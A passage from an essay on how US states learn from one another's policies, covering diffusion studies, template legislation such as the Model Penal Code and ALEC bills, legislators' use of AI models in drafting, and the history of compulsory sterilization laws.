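The weak point is the assumption that prices in the two states would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers usually check whether they did so in earlier years, but can't check whether they would have continued to. The choice of comparison state can reverse the answer. If the price in Texas fell by 18 cents, a comparison with Texas would suggest that the law had raised Oklahoma's price by 3 cents. A study is therefore more reliable when many states pass a law at different times and many others never pass it. If all of them pass it in the same year, no state is left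 for comparison.

Ice regulation suits state experiments unusually well because ice melts in transit. Justice Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* explains that a distant plant could not compete with a local one, so Oklahoma's law would hardly have affected Kansas. Marijuana is easier to carry across state lines. After Colorado legalised its sale, Nebraska and Oklahoma tried to sue Colorado in the Supreme Court, which refused to hear the case by seven votes to two. Golden and Levinson, in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, use this dispute to argue that experiments without risk to other states are the exception. Effects on other states also make experiments harder to measure. If Coloradan marijuana raises consumption in Nebraska, a study that uses Nebraska as its comparison will underestimate the effect of legalisation.

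Economists measure the effects of only some state laws. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, searched 11,316 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued between 2012 and 2021, and found 170 that used differences between states' policies. After excluding papers that didn't fit their study, they could extract the dates of 53 policies. Their main database of state laws lists more than 700. Other researchers will have studied some of the rest, but many state laws have probably never been carefully evaluated.

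### Why a state might wait for its neighbour

A state that tries a new policy pays for the trial and takes the blame if it fails, while every other state can copy a success. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that politicians who want to keep their jobs therefore have reason to let others go first, so a federation may produce too few experiments. American welfare reform in the 1990s offers some support for this argument. Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, in *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, found that governors who could not run again experimented more than governors seeking re-election.

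In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) present a simple model of policy experimentation by two states. Developing a new policy costs k. The policy works with probability p, and a working policy is worth 1 to a state that uses it. A state on its own will experiment whenever p is greater than k.

Suppose the state has a neighbour with identical tastes that is already experimenting. The state's own trial makes a difference only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The probability of that is p(1 − p), so the trial is worthwhile only if p(1 − p) is at least k. If p is 0.5 and k is 0.3, a lone state would experiment, since 0.5 is more than 0.3, but the state with the neighbour would not, since 0.25 is less than 0.3. Only one of the two states then experiments, and the chance of finding a working policy is 50 per cent instead of 75. The second trial would have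 been worth 0.5 to the two states together, which is more than its cost of 0.3.

Differences in taste weaken the temptation to wait, because a state gains less from copying a neighbour's policy that suits it badly. In the example, both states experiment as long as each would lose at least 0.2, a fifth of the value of a working policy, by using the other's policy. Callander and Harstad show that states whose tastes are somewhat closer than this deliberately choose policies that are less useful to each other, to stop the neighbour from waiting. Both would be better off if they tried policies nearer the middle instead.

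One remedy in the model is a central government that will later impose a single policy on both states. Each state then wants its own policy to win, so it may experiment more and choose something the other could accept. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament. Once the tournament ends, errors in the winning policy are harder to catch, because both states live under it and neither has a different policy to compare it with.

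Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, doubt that policy experiments need federalism. A central government can try different policies in different places, and Britain ran well over 100 pilot schemes in five years, according to a 2003 survey. In their model, a national government usually runs at least as many trials as independent local governments would, partly because a candidate for national office can win while losing some districts. Such a candidate can impose risky trials on the districts that were going to vote for someone else.

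They also found that when one option looks more promising than the rest, independent local governments all try it, wasting trials that a central government would spread over several options. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, was more hopeful. He found that a local government learns more by trying something its neighbours have not tried, so free-riding can produce variety. But he assumed that a central government could try only one policy at a time. The disagreement about variety seems to depend mainly on how the options look beforehand. States gain by spreading out if several options look about equally good, but if they all agree on a favourite, they tend to choose it.

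### Interest groups and parties

Despite these obstacles, states pass many new laws. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, attribute this to networks of interest groups, activists and funders outside government, which do most of the work of producing new policies and reward the politicians who adopt them. They consider these networks the real laboratories. For example, soon after Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016, the state changed its rules for public-sector unions. The new law drew heavily on a proposal from a national conservative group, and another national group campaigned for it with mailers and advertisements.

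If this is right, fifty legislatures may be trying out the ideas of a few dozen networks, and they reduce the variety further when they copy bill text. The networks also have little interest in learning from a trial. A group that already believes public-sector unions do harm wants its law in as many states as possible, and it will not wait ten years to see how the law works in Iowa.

In their main study, DellaVigna and Kim tracked how 602 state policies spread from one state to another from the 1950s to 2020. For each year and each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they measured whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict. They did this for several kinds of similarity at once, on a scale where 0 means similar states adopted about as often as others and 1 means far more often. The table converts some of their results into the factor by which a move from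 0 to 1 multiplied a state's odds of adopting the policy that year.

| States that had already adopted the policy | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| States with a similar Republican vote | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| States under the full control of the same party | no consistent effect | 1.9 |

In the spread of state laws, neighbours matter about as much as they did fifty years ago, but party now matters more. DellaVigna and Kim caution that these patterns do not prove cause. Neighbouring states may adopt the same law because they learn from each other or because they face the same problem. However, DellaVigna and Kim also looked at states that moved from divided government to one-party control. In the last two decades, such a change made laws aligned with the governing party more likely to pass, but had no effect on laws with support from both parties.

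Their clearest example is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States could join from 1966, and 37 did so within two years. A state's politics did not predict when it joined. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the federal government offered to pay the whole cost of covering more people until 2016, and at least 90 per cent afterwards. This time Republican states held back, although a larger share of their residents would have gained coverage.

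If states learned mainly from results, effective policies should spread across party lines more easily than ineffective ones. DellaVigna and Kim could check this only for policies that economists had evaluated, and among those, the influence of party grew for effective and ineffective policies alike. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach instead studied whether policies had helped the politicians who passed them win votes. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank that interviewed him, he found that states copy these vote-winning policies only from states controlled by the same party.

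Party loyalty makes states worse at learning from one another but preserves variation in their policies. Bunk's *American Federalism Isn't a Boon for Democracy — It's a Disease*, a review of Grumbach's book, describes Republican and Democratic states moving apart in almost every area of policy. The notable exception is mass incarceration, which both parties invested in. Anyone who thinks long sentences were a mistake therefore has fewer American states to cite as alternatives than someone who objects to a state's abortion law or minimum wage.

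### Pilot projects in China

China has tried out policies more systematically than almost any other country, and its record shows how learning can go wrong even when a government wants to learn. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. Typically a ministry chose some provinces, local governments there ran the trial, and the ministry extended the policy nationwide if it judged the trial a success.

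More than 80 per cent of the experiments took place in sites that were better off than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politics. Local leaders with a good chance of promotion were keener to take part, and ministers' personal ties influenced which places they picked. Local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area during the trial, but not when the policy went national.

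A difference-in-differences comparison would not solve either problem. It removes the advantage that a rich city had before the trial. But if a policy works better in rich cities with generous budgets, the comparison will correctly estimate its effect in those cities, and a poor county can't expect the same result.

The central government did not fully allow for this. Trials were substantially more likely to become national policy if they took place in better-off sites, or in places that received unexpected land revenue during the trial, although that money had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After the national launch, places that resembled the test sites benefited substantially more than others, so results across the country fell short of what the trials had suggested. The system had variation, measurement and a government with the power to act, but one central government judged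 the results and tended to overrate policies for the same reasons each time, whereas fifty state governments judging the same trials might have made different mistakes.

### Same-sex marriage after Massachusetts

The policies discussed so far have results that people can count. Gardner doubts that the laboratory metaphor suits judgments about rights. Suppose one state gives more protection to suspects whom the police have searched unlawfully, and a little more crime follows. Even with an exact measure of the increase, judges elsewhere would still have to decide how much crime the extra privacy was worth. Gardner adds that protecting a right is largely a goal in itself, not a means to another.

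Same-sex marriage in the United States shows how useful it can be to compare states. The highest court of Massachusetts ruled 4–3 in November 2003 that the state could not deny marriage to same-sex couples, and the first couples married in May 2004. For about four years no other state allowed it. Connecticut followed in 2008 and Iowa in 2009. *The Ties that Bind Us*, a study of how policies spread, uses Iowa, halfway across the country, as an example of a law that did not simply spread between neighbouring states.

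Some opponents of same-sex marriage had predicted that fewer men and women would marry each other, that more would divorce, or that children would suffer. Researchers could test these claims by comparing changes in Massachusetts with changes in states that kept the old rule, and later studies of this kind generally found no such harm. Because Massachusetts was at first the only state with the new rule, researchers would have had trouble detecting a small effect, but they could have detected a collapse of marriage.

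Other opponents held that marriage by its nature joins a man and a woman. That view did not imply that divorce would rise, so a steady divorce rate is no evidence against it. Likewise, a small rise would not have refuted supporters who thought the state owes all couples equal treatment. The research tested the argument's factual premises and gave people who relied on them reason to change their minds, but it could not test premises about what matters.

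Dorf and Sabel (1998) argue in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* that this division between facts and values is too neat, because people's idea of a right changes as governments try different ways of carrying it out. Vermont's civil unions fit the argument well. From 2000 they gave same-sex couples the state's legal benefits of marriage without the name, which let people ask whether the name itself mattered. In 2004 the Massachusetts court advised legislators that civil unions would not be enough.

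Differences between states can also expose a moral error without any measurement. A bad law often survives because most people can't imagine the alternative or assume it would be unworkable. Until 2004, an American who argued for same-sex marriage had to describe marriages that existed nowhere in the country. After that, married same-sex couples could describe what marriage had changed for them when one of them was in hospital or a child started school, and their neighbours could say that their own marriages were the same as before. Such testimony can reveal harms that no study has recorded because nobody thought to ask about them.

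Spillovers between states help here, because a moral argument benefits from contact between the two sides. Couples who had married in Massachusetts moved to other states, visited their parents and applied for jobs, so people who had never voted for the new rule met families who lived by it. Gerken and Dawson, in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, defend such spillovers as an essential part of democracy. Golden and Levinson are right that spillovers make a state a poor laboratory, since an experiment needs the two sides kept apart.

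Testimony has limits as evidence. A working alternative proves that a rule is possible, not that it is right, and defenders of segregation could also point to towns that seemed orderly. Testimony also persuades only listeners who are willing to believe the speaker. The early reaction to same-sex marriage in Massachusetts was mostly hostile, and thirteen states wrote bans into their constitutions in 2004. Public support then rose from roughly two in five Americans to three in five by 2015, but it had been rising since the 1990s, so the example of Massachusetts can't explain the whole increase. When the Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country that year, most of the states that already allowed it did so because a court had required it, not because their legislators had studied Massachusetts.

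### When every state consults the same model

If governors, legislative staff and policy evaluators all take advice from one AI model, states remain free to choose differently but may try a narrower range of policies. Suppose there are five possible policies for a common problem, with independent chances of working of 50, 40, 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and that a policy that works in one state works in all of them. If ten states try each policy, the chance that at least one works is about 91 per cent. If all fifty try the model's top recommendation, it is 50 per cent. Cai and Treisman described this kind of crowding, and a shared adviser makes it more likely by recommending the same policy to every state.

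The model could also be told to recommend different policies to different states, as a sensible central government would. But a governor who asks which policy is best for Ohio will not want to be told to try the fourth-best one so that Indiana can learn from it.

Cheap advice might still increase the number of experiments. In Callander and Harstad's example, the second state waits because a trial costs 0.3 and is worth only 0.25 to it. If an AI model that drafts the law and designs the evaluation cuts the cost to 0.2, both states will experiment. But the gain depends on the two trials succeeding or failing independently. If both states try the same policy and it is bound to work in both or in neither, the second trial adds no information.

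The evaluators would probably also measure the same things. A model asked to assess Oklahoma's ice law might suggest tracking the price of ice and the number of towns with a regular supply. These are sensible choices, but if every state made them, no state would count people like Liebmann, who wanted to open an ice plant and could not.

Interpreting the results also involves choices. The invented ice law appeared to lower prices by 5 cents if an analyst compared Oklahoma with Kansas, but to raise them by 3 cents if the analyst used Texas instead. Several analysts working separately would probably disagree, which would show legislators that the finding was fragile. Analysts who all relied on one model would be more likely to pick the same comparison state and miss this. A good model, however, would probably avoid the Chinese ministries' mistakes and check whether the test sites were richer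 than average. It might also persuade a governor to take seriously a result from a state run by the other party, which few governors now seem inclined to do.

When states must judge the value of a result as well as measure it, the model's values would affect every state's decision in the same way. Each state that considered Gardner's tradeoff between privacy and crime would start from the same view of how much privacy is worth, so comparing the states would provide little evidence of whether that view was mistaken.

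Several sources of difference among states do not depend on advice. Party control is now a better predictor than location of which laws a state adopts, and a legislator who must please party donors may ignore even a good recommendation from a model. Partisanship leaves something closer to two camps than to fifty separate judgments, however, and it preserves the least difference on questions where the parties agree. Accidents, such as a referendum that fails by a few hundred votes or a judge who retires a year early, also produce variation. The results of a law do not depend on what the model predicted, so a large practical failure, such as a jump in road deaths, would still show up in the records.

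Records seldom reveal moral errors, so exposing them depends more on some state having a different rule. In 2003, Massachusetts's highest court ruled for same-sex marriage by one vote. Had the judges consulted a model that described the prevailing law, its answer would have been, correctly, that no American state allowed same-sex couples to marry. If that had changed the mind of one judge in the majority, the country would probably have had no married same-sex couples to learn from until at least 2008. A model with different leanings might instead have led all fifty states to allow same-sex marriage years earlier. That would have spared many couples a long wait, but the model's moral mistakes would have spread just as widely.

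## Model codes, uniform acts and template bills

Legislators took the text of their laws from shared sources long before they could consult AI models. *Template legislation* is draft law that one body writes for many legislatures to enact. Every state that enacts a template unchanged also enacts its mistakes, so a popular template works like an adviser that many legislatures share on one subject. Americans have written templates for more than a century, long enough to see how the mistakes spread and what stopped them.

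### The Uniform Law Commission

The Uniform Law Commission drafts laws to prevent conflicts between state rules. For example, if a furniture maker in Ohio ships chairs to a shop in Georgia and they burn on the way, and the two states have different rules about who bears the loss, the maker and the shop will probably go to court over which rule applies. The Commission first met in 1892, and every state sends commissioners, who must be lawyers and receive no salary. A uniform law takes effect only in states whose legislatures adopt it.

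The Commission's process usually takes at least four years, according to LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015). A study committee first researches whether a subject needs a uniform law. If the Commission agrees that one is needed, it appoints a drafting committee and hires an expert, called the reporter, to write the text. Advisers from the American Bar Association and observers from interested groups take part. The meetings are open to the public and the drafts go online, according to the Commission's *Drafting Committees* page. All the commissioners then debate the draft section by section at two or more annual meetings. Finally the states vote, with one vote each. An act needs the votes of a majority of the states present, and of at least twenty states in all.

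The best-known result is the Uniform Commercial Code, which the Commission wrote with the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It covers sales, bank payments and secured loans, and all fifty states have enacted all or part of it. Pennsylvania was the first to enact it, in 1953. New York asked its own law revision commission to study the code, and in 1956 that commission reported that the text was not yet fit to enact. The drafters rewrote much of it, and most states adopted the improved version. If New York had copied Pennsylvania, the mistakes in the original text would probably have spread to many more states.

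The drafters also gave up Article 6 of the code, which required anyone buying a shop's whole stock to warn the shop's creditors first, so that a dishonest owner could not sell everything and disappear with the money. By 1989 creditors had better ways to protect themselves and the rule mostly burdened honest sales, so the Commission recommended that states repeal it, and most did.

Uniformity does little harm in commercial law because many of its questions have several acceptable answers. Ohio and Georgia need to agree on whether the buyer or the seller bears the loss when a shipment of chairs burns, but which one they choose matters much less. Criminal law has fewer questions of that kind.

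### The Model Penal Code and rape in marriage

The American Law Institute published its Model Penal Code in 1962, after ten years of drafting and debate. American criminal law was then a patchwork of old statutes and court rulings. About two-thirds of the states later used the model to rewrite their criminal codes, copying some parts closely and ignoring others.

Under the Model Penal Code of 1962, a man could not be guilty of raping his wife. The states already had this exemption, which lawyers usually traced to the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale. But the code extended it to unmarried couples who lived together as husband and wife, and withdrew it only from spouses living apart under a court decree. Several states then extended their own exemptions to unmarried couples. One of the most respected criminal law projects of its day had endorsed an old moral error and widened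 it. Ten years of debate had not removed the exemption, presumably because most of the lawyers who read the drafts saw nothing wrong with it.

The states began to correct the Model Penal Code's error of exempting husbands from rape law before the American Law Institute, which drafted the code, did. Nebraska abolished its exemption in 1976, New York's highest court struck down that state's exemption in 1984, and by 1993 every state had made rape within marriage a crime in at least some circumstances. The Institute was still defending the exemption in its 1980 commentary on the code. It began to revise the sexual offences in 2012, and its members approved a version without the general exemption about ten years later. Nebraska could act earlier because the model code had no legal force.

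The Model Penal Code also helped states correct a moral error. It did not list private homosexual acts between consenting adults as crimes, and in 1961 Illinois, drawing on the code's drafts, became the first state to repeal its law against such acts. By 1980 about twenty states had done so, many of them while adopting new codes based on the model. A template spreads its authors' judgment, good or bad, to legislators who might never have raised the question themselves. Harry Laughlin's 1922 model sterilization law spread a far worse idea in this way.

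### Bills from interest groups

Anyone can write a template, and most interest groups do it without open meetings. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and The Arizona Republic published a two-year investigation of copied bills. The two newspapers used a program to compare the wording of nearly a million bills with known templates. Over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from templates, and more than 2,100 of these became law. The true number is higher, because the program could not detect bills that expressed a template's ideas in different words.

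One of the templates, the Asbestos Transparency Act, came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an industry-supported group that writes bills for state legislators. It required people with a cancer caused by asbestos to seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company. That can take up to a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Legislators introduced the bill in at least 32 states, and 12 states enacted it. The same lawyer, who co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force, testified for it as an expert in at least 13 states, and in several of them nobody told the legislators about his role at ALEC.

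Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and 20 either did not know where their bill had come from or said that they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 copied bills without knowing they were copied, because legislators there recruit co-sponsors with a short memo that leaves out the bill's text and its author. A state's drafting files would often show who wrote a bill, but the Center for Public Integrity found that more than half of the states keep them confidential. Wisconsin makes its files public, and one showed that business groups had helped draft a bill that made it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers.

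Gray and co-authors (2018) compared the wording of bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. Less professional legislatures, roughly those with short sessions, low pay and few staff, copied more text from earlier adopters. They measured copying by *cosine similarity*, which compares how often each word appears in two texts and scores the pair from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). This method is good at finding borrowed text, but it can't show whether two laws have the same effect, because the score barely changes if one law says that the police "shall" do something and the other says "shall not".

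### The Basel rules and the crash of 2008

The template with the widest reach came from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank regulators that, like the Uniform Law Commission, has no power to make law. Its 1988 agreement set how much capital a bank should hold. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The formula called for $8 of capital for every $100 a bank lent to an ordinary business and $4 for every $100 of home mortgages. More than 100 countries adopted the agreement.

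A bank needed no capital to back a promise to lend that lasted a year or less. Banks in several countries took advantage of this by setting up separate companies that borrowed money for a few weeks at a time and bought securities backed by mortgages and other loans. The banks promised, typically for 364 days, to lend to these companies if other lenders stopped. The other lenders did stop in August 2007, and some banks had far too little capital for the losses that came back to them. Germany's state development bank had to rescue one of these banks, IKB.

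Spain's central bank had amended the template to make banks hold as much capital for these companies' assets as for their own, and Spanish banks hardly used the arrangement. Regulators elsewhere could have noticed the difference before 2007, but no losses had yet drawn their attention to it. The amendment protected Spain from only one mistake, since its banks later lost heavily on ordinary loans to property developers.

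A common rule can also make banks more alike. If regulators everywhere treat the same assets as safe, banks everywhere have a reason to buy them, and may fail together if those assets lose value. In 2010 the Basel Committee added a simpler requirement to its risk-based one, a minimum ratio of capital to all assets, regardless of how safe they seem. A bank that meets the risk-based requirement because the committee misjudged some asset may still fail the simpler one.

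### What limited the damage

Several features of templates limited how far their mistakes spread and how long they lasted. Opponents could ask who wrote a template and what the writer stood to gain. After journalists reported in 2024 that the software company Workday had promoted a model bill on AI, fewer new bills resembled it, and *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025) says the publicity may be part of the reason. The more careful drafters published their drafts before any state voted. Because the final wording was fixed, a program could search a million bills for it.

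States also seldom adopted a template in full. Legislatures often use model acts as a starting point and adopt only parts of them, according to Capitol Weekly, and they can change those parts, as Spain's regulators did. Finally, the drafters could revise the original and tell everyone who had used it. These protections worked unevenly, since interest groups skipped the public drafts and the marital exemption survived in the model code for about sixty years.

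### AI in the drafting office

A uniform act goes through years of committee work before any legislature sees it. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) pointed out that AI needed no such procedure to enter lawmaking, because a single legislator or aide can use it to draft a bill.

The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state legislators and their staff, found that 20 per cent of legislative staff used AI at work in 2024 and 44 per cent in 2025. Over the same year, the share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20 to 23.5 per cent, according to McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* (2026). The most common tools were ChatGPT and Copilot. The survey covered every kind of work, including summaries and emails, so it doesn't measure how many people draft bills with AI. Some staff probably did not admit to using it, and the figures are now more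 than a year old.

The US House of Representatives bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House rules forbid staff to let AI finalise legislation. Nobody the newspaper asked could name anyone whom either chamber of Congress had formally disciplined for breaking its AI rules, and most staff said they didn't know the rules. In the summer of 2026, one office filed an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded".

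Drafting lawyers are supposed to catch such mistakes before a bill becomes law. Stan reports that the House's own drafting office is struggling to keep up, and that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch, according to a person who has advised the office on AI. More than half of those lawyers have less than ten years of service. In Kansas, the state House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026. The legislature's chief technology officer opposes using AI to write the text of bills. He told Irwin (2026), in *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, that adding or dropping a single "not" can change what a bill means.

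South Dakota's legislature has the smallest staff in the country, about 60 people according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes how its members now use AI to make up for the small staff. Representative Kent Roe runs all his bill drafts through Grok. Representative Scott Odenbach has asked Grok for first drafts of bills but could not recall which ones.

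Some of this use of AI should help states learn from one another. Senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat, and AI summaries showed her where to look. A Vermont legislator uses AI during hearings to check what lobbyists say, and told The Economist that she had caught some of them lying. Thomas Murt could probably have learned in a few minutes what his 72 bills would do if he had been able to give a model their full text.

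### Nine answers out of ten

Roe decides when to trust Grok by asking it the same question ten times. He told Hult that ten different answers mean it isn't working, but if nine of the ten are very similar, "it's doing its job". He told The Economist that he occasionally repeats a prompt a hundred times.

Asking an AI tool the same question repeatedly is a reasonable defence against guessing. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's legislative research council, asked one about an obscure point and received a citation to a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he objected, he got an apology and a correction attributing the law to North Dakota, which had no such law either. Inventions like these tend to vary between attempts, so asking ten times would often expose them.

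A consistent mistake would easily pass the test, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy will show the same wrong weight ten times in a row. A repeated answer, like a second expert's agreement, is evidence only if it is more likely when the first answer was right than when it was wrong.

Suppose that a model is wrong on 5 per cent of questions. On 3 per cent it is guessing, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next. On the other 2 per cent it has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer almost every time. Roe's test would remove the guesses, so about 2 per cent of the answers that pass would be wrong, instead of 5. Roe would be right to feel more confident, but legislators in Kansas and Vermont who ask the same model would run into the same errors on that 2 per cent. Repeating the question removes the errors that might have stayed in one state but leaves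 the ones that all the states would share, much as ordinary testing may have removed the idiosyncratic faults from Knight and Leveson's programs and left the common ones.

### Traces of AI in official documents

Surveys depend on what people admit, so some researchers check documents for AI writing instead. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (2026), used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check the entire Congressional Record and every bill from the current Congress and the previous one. In the latest three months, 25 per cent of the documents in the Record were AI-generated. AI had largely written about 26 per cent of the written remarks that members add to the Record, many of them congratulations and tributes, but only about 3 per cent of the floor speeches.

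Decker then had Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was on five scales: economic, social, spending, the scope of the federal government, and partisanship. The ratings agreed well with a standard measure of members' ideology. In both parties, AI-written texts in the Record were more socially progressive than human-written ones, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties, even after Decker allowed for each member's ideology. AI-written bills leaned the same way, but less, and the lean seemed to come from resolutions, since substantive legislation showed no difference. Decker concluded that there was no sign so far of AI influencing legislation.

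Decker suspects that the progressive lean comes partly from the models' writing style and partly from which texts members choose to use AI for, so it may not mean that AI changed anyone's views. A member might use AI for a tribute to a local nurse but not for a speech on border security. Claude may also have rated AI prose as more progressive because of its style, since Claude and many of the writers were language models.

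The reassuring result about bills is narrow because it relies on left-right scales. When researchers asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly every model answered 24 hours, which is not an especially left-wing or right-wing position. If fifty legislatures wrote that number into law on a model's advice, Decker's ratings would not change. The study is also preliminary, and Decker has already withdrawn one result, that staff carry their AI habits from office to office, after finding a statistical mistake.

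In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran the same software on 3,068 documents from ten government-related sources in the United States and China. It flagged almost nothing from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In the first months of 2026, it flagged an average of 5 per cent of the text in the American documents and 7 per cent in the Chinese ones, with wide margins of error. Four of the ten sources had a statistically significant amount of flagged text.

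China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules for AI services, had the highest average, 13 per cent. The highest American figure was 10 per cent, for an Army journal. The software found no AI text in releases from the White House science office or in federal regulatory documents about AI, although only five of the White House releases dated from 2026. Few outsiders have tested the software on Chinese, and it can't identify which model wrote a passage. That last limit matters most for correlated error, because officials in Beijing and Washington who use different models have less in common than officials in two American states who all use ChatGPT.

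### Little copying so far

State AI bills show little shared drafting, although it should be easy to see in a new field where legislatures had few old statutes to work from. Eunji Emily Kim's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), examined more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found limited reuse of text between states. Repetition was more common within a state, where legislators reintroduced old bills or filed duplicates in the same session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2026), a conference summary that seems to describe the same bills, adds that when states did copy from each other, they mostly copied definitions.

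Pham and colleagues compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI with three known templates, including Workday's. They counted a match when at least ten sentences of the template had close counterparts in the bill, and at most 25 bills matched any of the three. States do coordinate in other ways. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a July 2026 Illinois safety law as the third in a set that looks deliberately coordinated. But Illinois also requires outside audits of AI companies' safety practices, which no other state does.

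This is good evidence that templates have not taken over AI lawmaking, but weaker evidence about AI drafting. Pham and colleagues stopped collecting bills in April 2025 and Kim's bills end that year, when legislative staff's use of AI had only just doubled. Both studies also looked for shared wording. Two legislators who ask the same model for a bill on tenants' rights may get the same rule in different sentences, and the program that found 10,000 copied bills would not detect the match.

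### A template and a model compared

| What limited the damage | Published template | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Named author | Usually known, though a sponsor may hide it | The company is known, but a sponsor need not mention the model |
| Public drafts | Yes for uniform acts, seldom for interest groups | None |
| Visible text | One text, which anyone can search for | New wording for each user |
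| Partial adoption | A state can see the whole and take some of it | A legislator can reject clauses, but there is no common original |
| Local amendment | Legislators and their lawyers make the changes | The model can make the changes itself |
| Later revision | The authors publish a new version and can urge repeal | The company updates the model, and old statutes stay as they are |

A language model has a clear advantage over a template because it can fit a draft to local law. Interest groups' template bills often leave a blank for the state's name. John Hughes, another South Dakota representative, knew little about property tax, and Grok helped him turn a first draft into one meant to fit the state's existing system. But amendments to a template were also a sign that someone local had considered the bill and disagreed with part of it. If the model makes the amendments too, fifty bills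 can differ in many details and still rest on the same judgment about what matters.

The lack of a visible original is harder to fix. Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, has proposed a constitutional amendment that would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. She did not explain how anyone would determine that, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). AI-detection software estimates how much of a text a model wrote, so it could miss a clause that a legislator wrote by hand from a model's idea. The surest record would be the prompts and answers. Washington State's legislature is considering whether staff prompts are public records, McNally reports. If they are, they could show where an AI draft came from, as Wisconsin's open files did for the asbestos bill, at least when staff use an official account.

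Without such a record, mistakes are much harder to correct. When the Uniform Law Commission decided that Article 6 had outlived its purpose, it could name the article, and every state knew whether it had enacted it. A company that finds a mistake in its model can correct its future advice, but it can't tell the states which of their statutes contain the mistake, and legislators like Odenbach may not remember.

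## Compulsory sterilization laws: one moral error across states and courts

Between 1907 and the 1970s, American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under laws that did not require their consent. Legislators, governors, voters, state judges and the Supreme Court all had chances to stop this, and some of them did for a time. The laws rested on *eugenics*, the belief that a society should improve its population by controlling who has children. Its supporters thought heredity caused much of the country's poverty, crime and mental disability. They worried most about the "feeble-minded", a loose label that doctors gave to people with intellectual disabilities and to many others who were merely poor or had had a child outside marriage.

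### Vetoes and court defeats

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (Laughlin, 1922) states that a surgeon named Harry Sharp had already performed 176 vasectomies at the state reformatory, on men who had reportedly asked for them. The new law let a committee of doctors order the operation for inmates it thought beyond improvement. Sharp operated on 118 more men before a new governor, Thomas Marshall, stopped the operations in 1909.

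Fourteen other states had followed Indiana by 1922, but governors had also vetoed six bills in five states. Samuel Pennypacker of Pennsylvania vetoed the earliest, in 1905. The bill would have let doctors at institutions for disabled children choose the "safest and most effective" operation to prevent reproduction, and Pennypacker mocked this wording by pointing out that that would be cutting off the children's heads. In his veto message, which Teaching American History reprints as *Veto of Pennsylvania Eugenics Law*, he also objected that parents had sent these children to be taught, and the state now proposed to experiment on them for the benefit of society. He wrote that scientists with experience of only one pursuit "sometimes need to be restrained".

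Oregon used nearly every safeguard in turn. The governor vetoed a sterilization bill in 1909, voters rejected a 1913 law in a referendum, and a court struck down a 1917 law in 1921. By then judges had ruled on sterilization laws in eight states, and only Washington's had survived. Washington and Nevada had passed almost the same law, which allowed courts to order sterilization as a punishment for rapists and habitual criminals. Washington's supreme court upheld its law because the state constitution banned cruel punishments and the court did not think a vasectomy was cruel. A federal judge struck down Nevada's law because that state's constitution banned "cruel or unusual" punishments and the judge found the operation unusual.

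Defenders of federalism could have been pleased with this record, since the laws differed, judges and governors had examined them, and many went unenforced. Wellerstein writes in *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"* that California was the only state that used its law heavily.

### A law written for its reviewers

Harry Laughlin ran the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre on Long Island, and spent ten years collecting these statutes, vetoes and rulings. The Municipal Court of Chicago published his book, with a foreword by its chief justice. Laughlin wrote that the state laws had "provided a laboratory for working out a model law", ten years before Justice Brandeis used the same metaphor in the Oklahoma ice case.

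The result that Laughlin studied most closely was whether judges would let a law stand. His model law answered their objections one by one.

| Objection | Courts that accepted it | Answer in the model law |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers only people in institutions | New Jersey (1913), New York (1918), Michigan (1918) | It covers everyone in the state |
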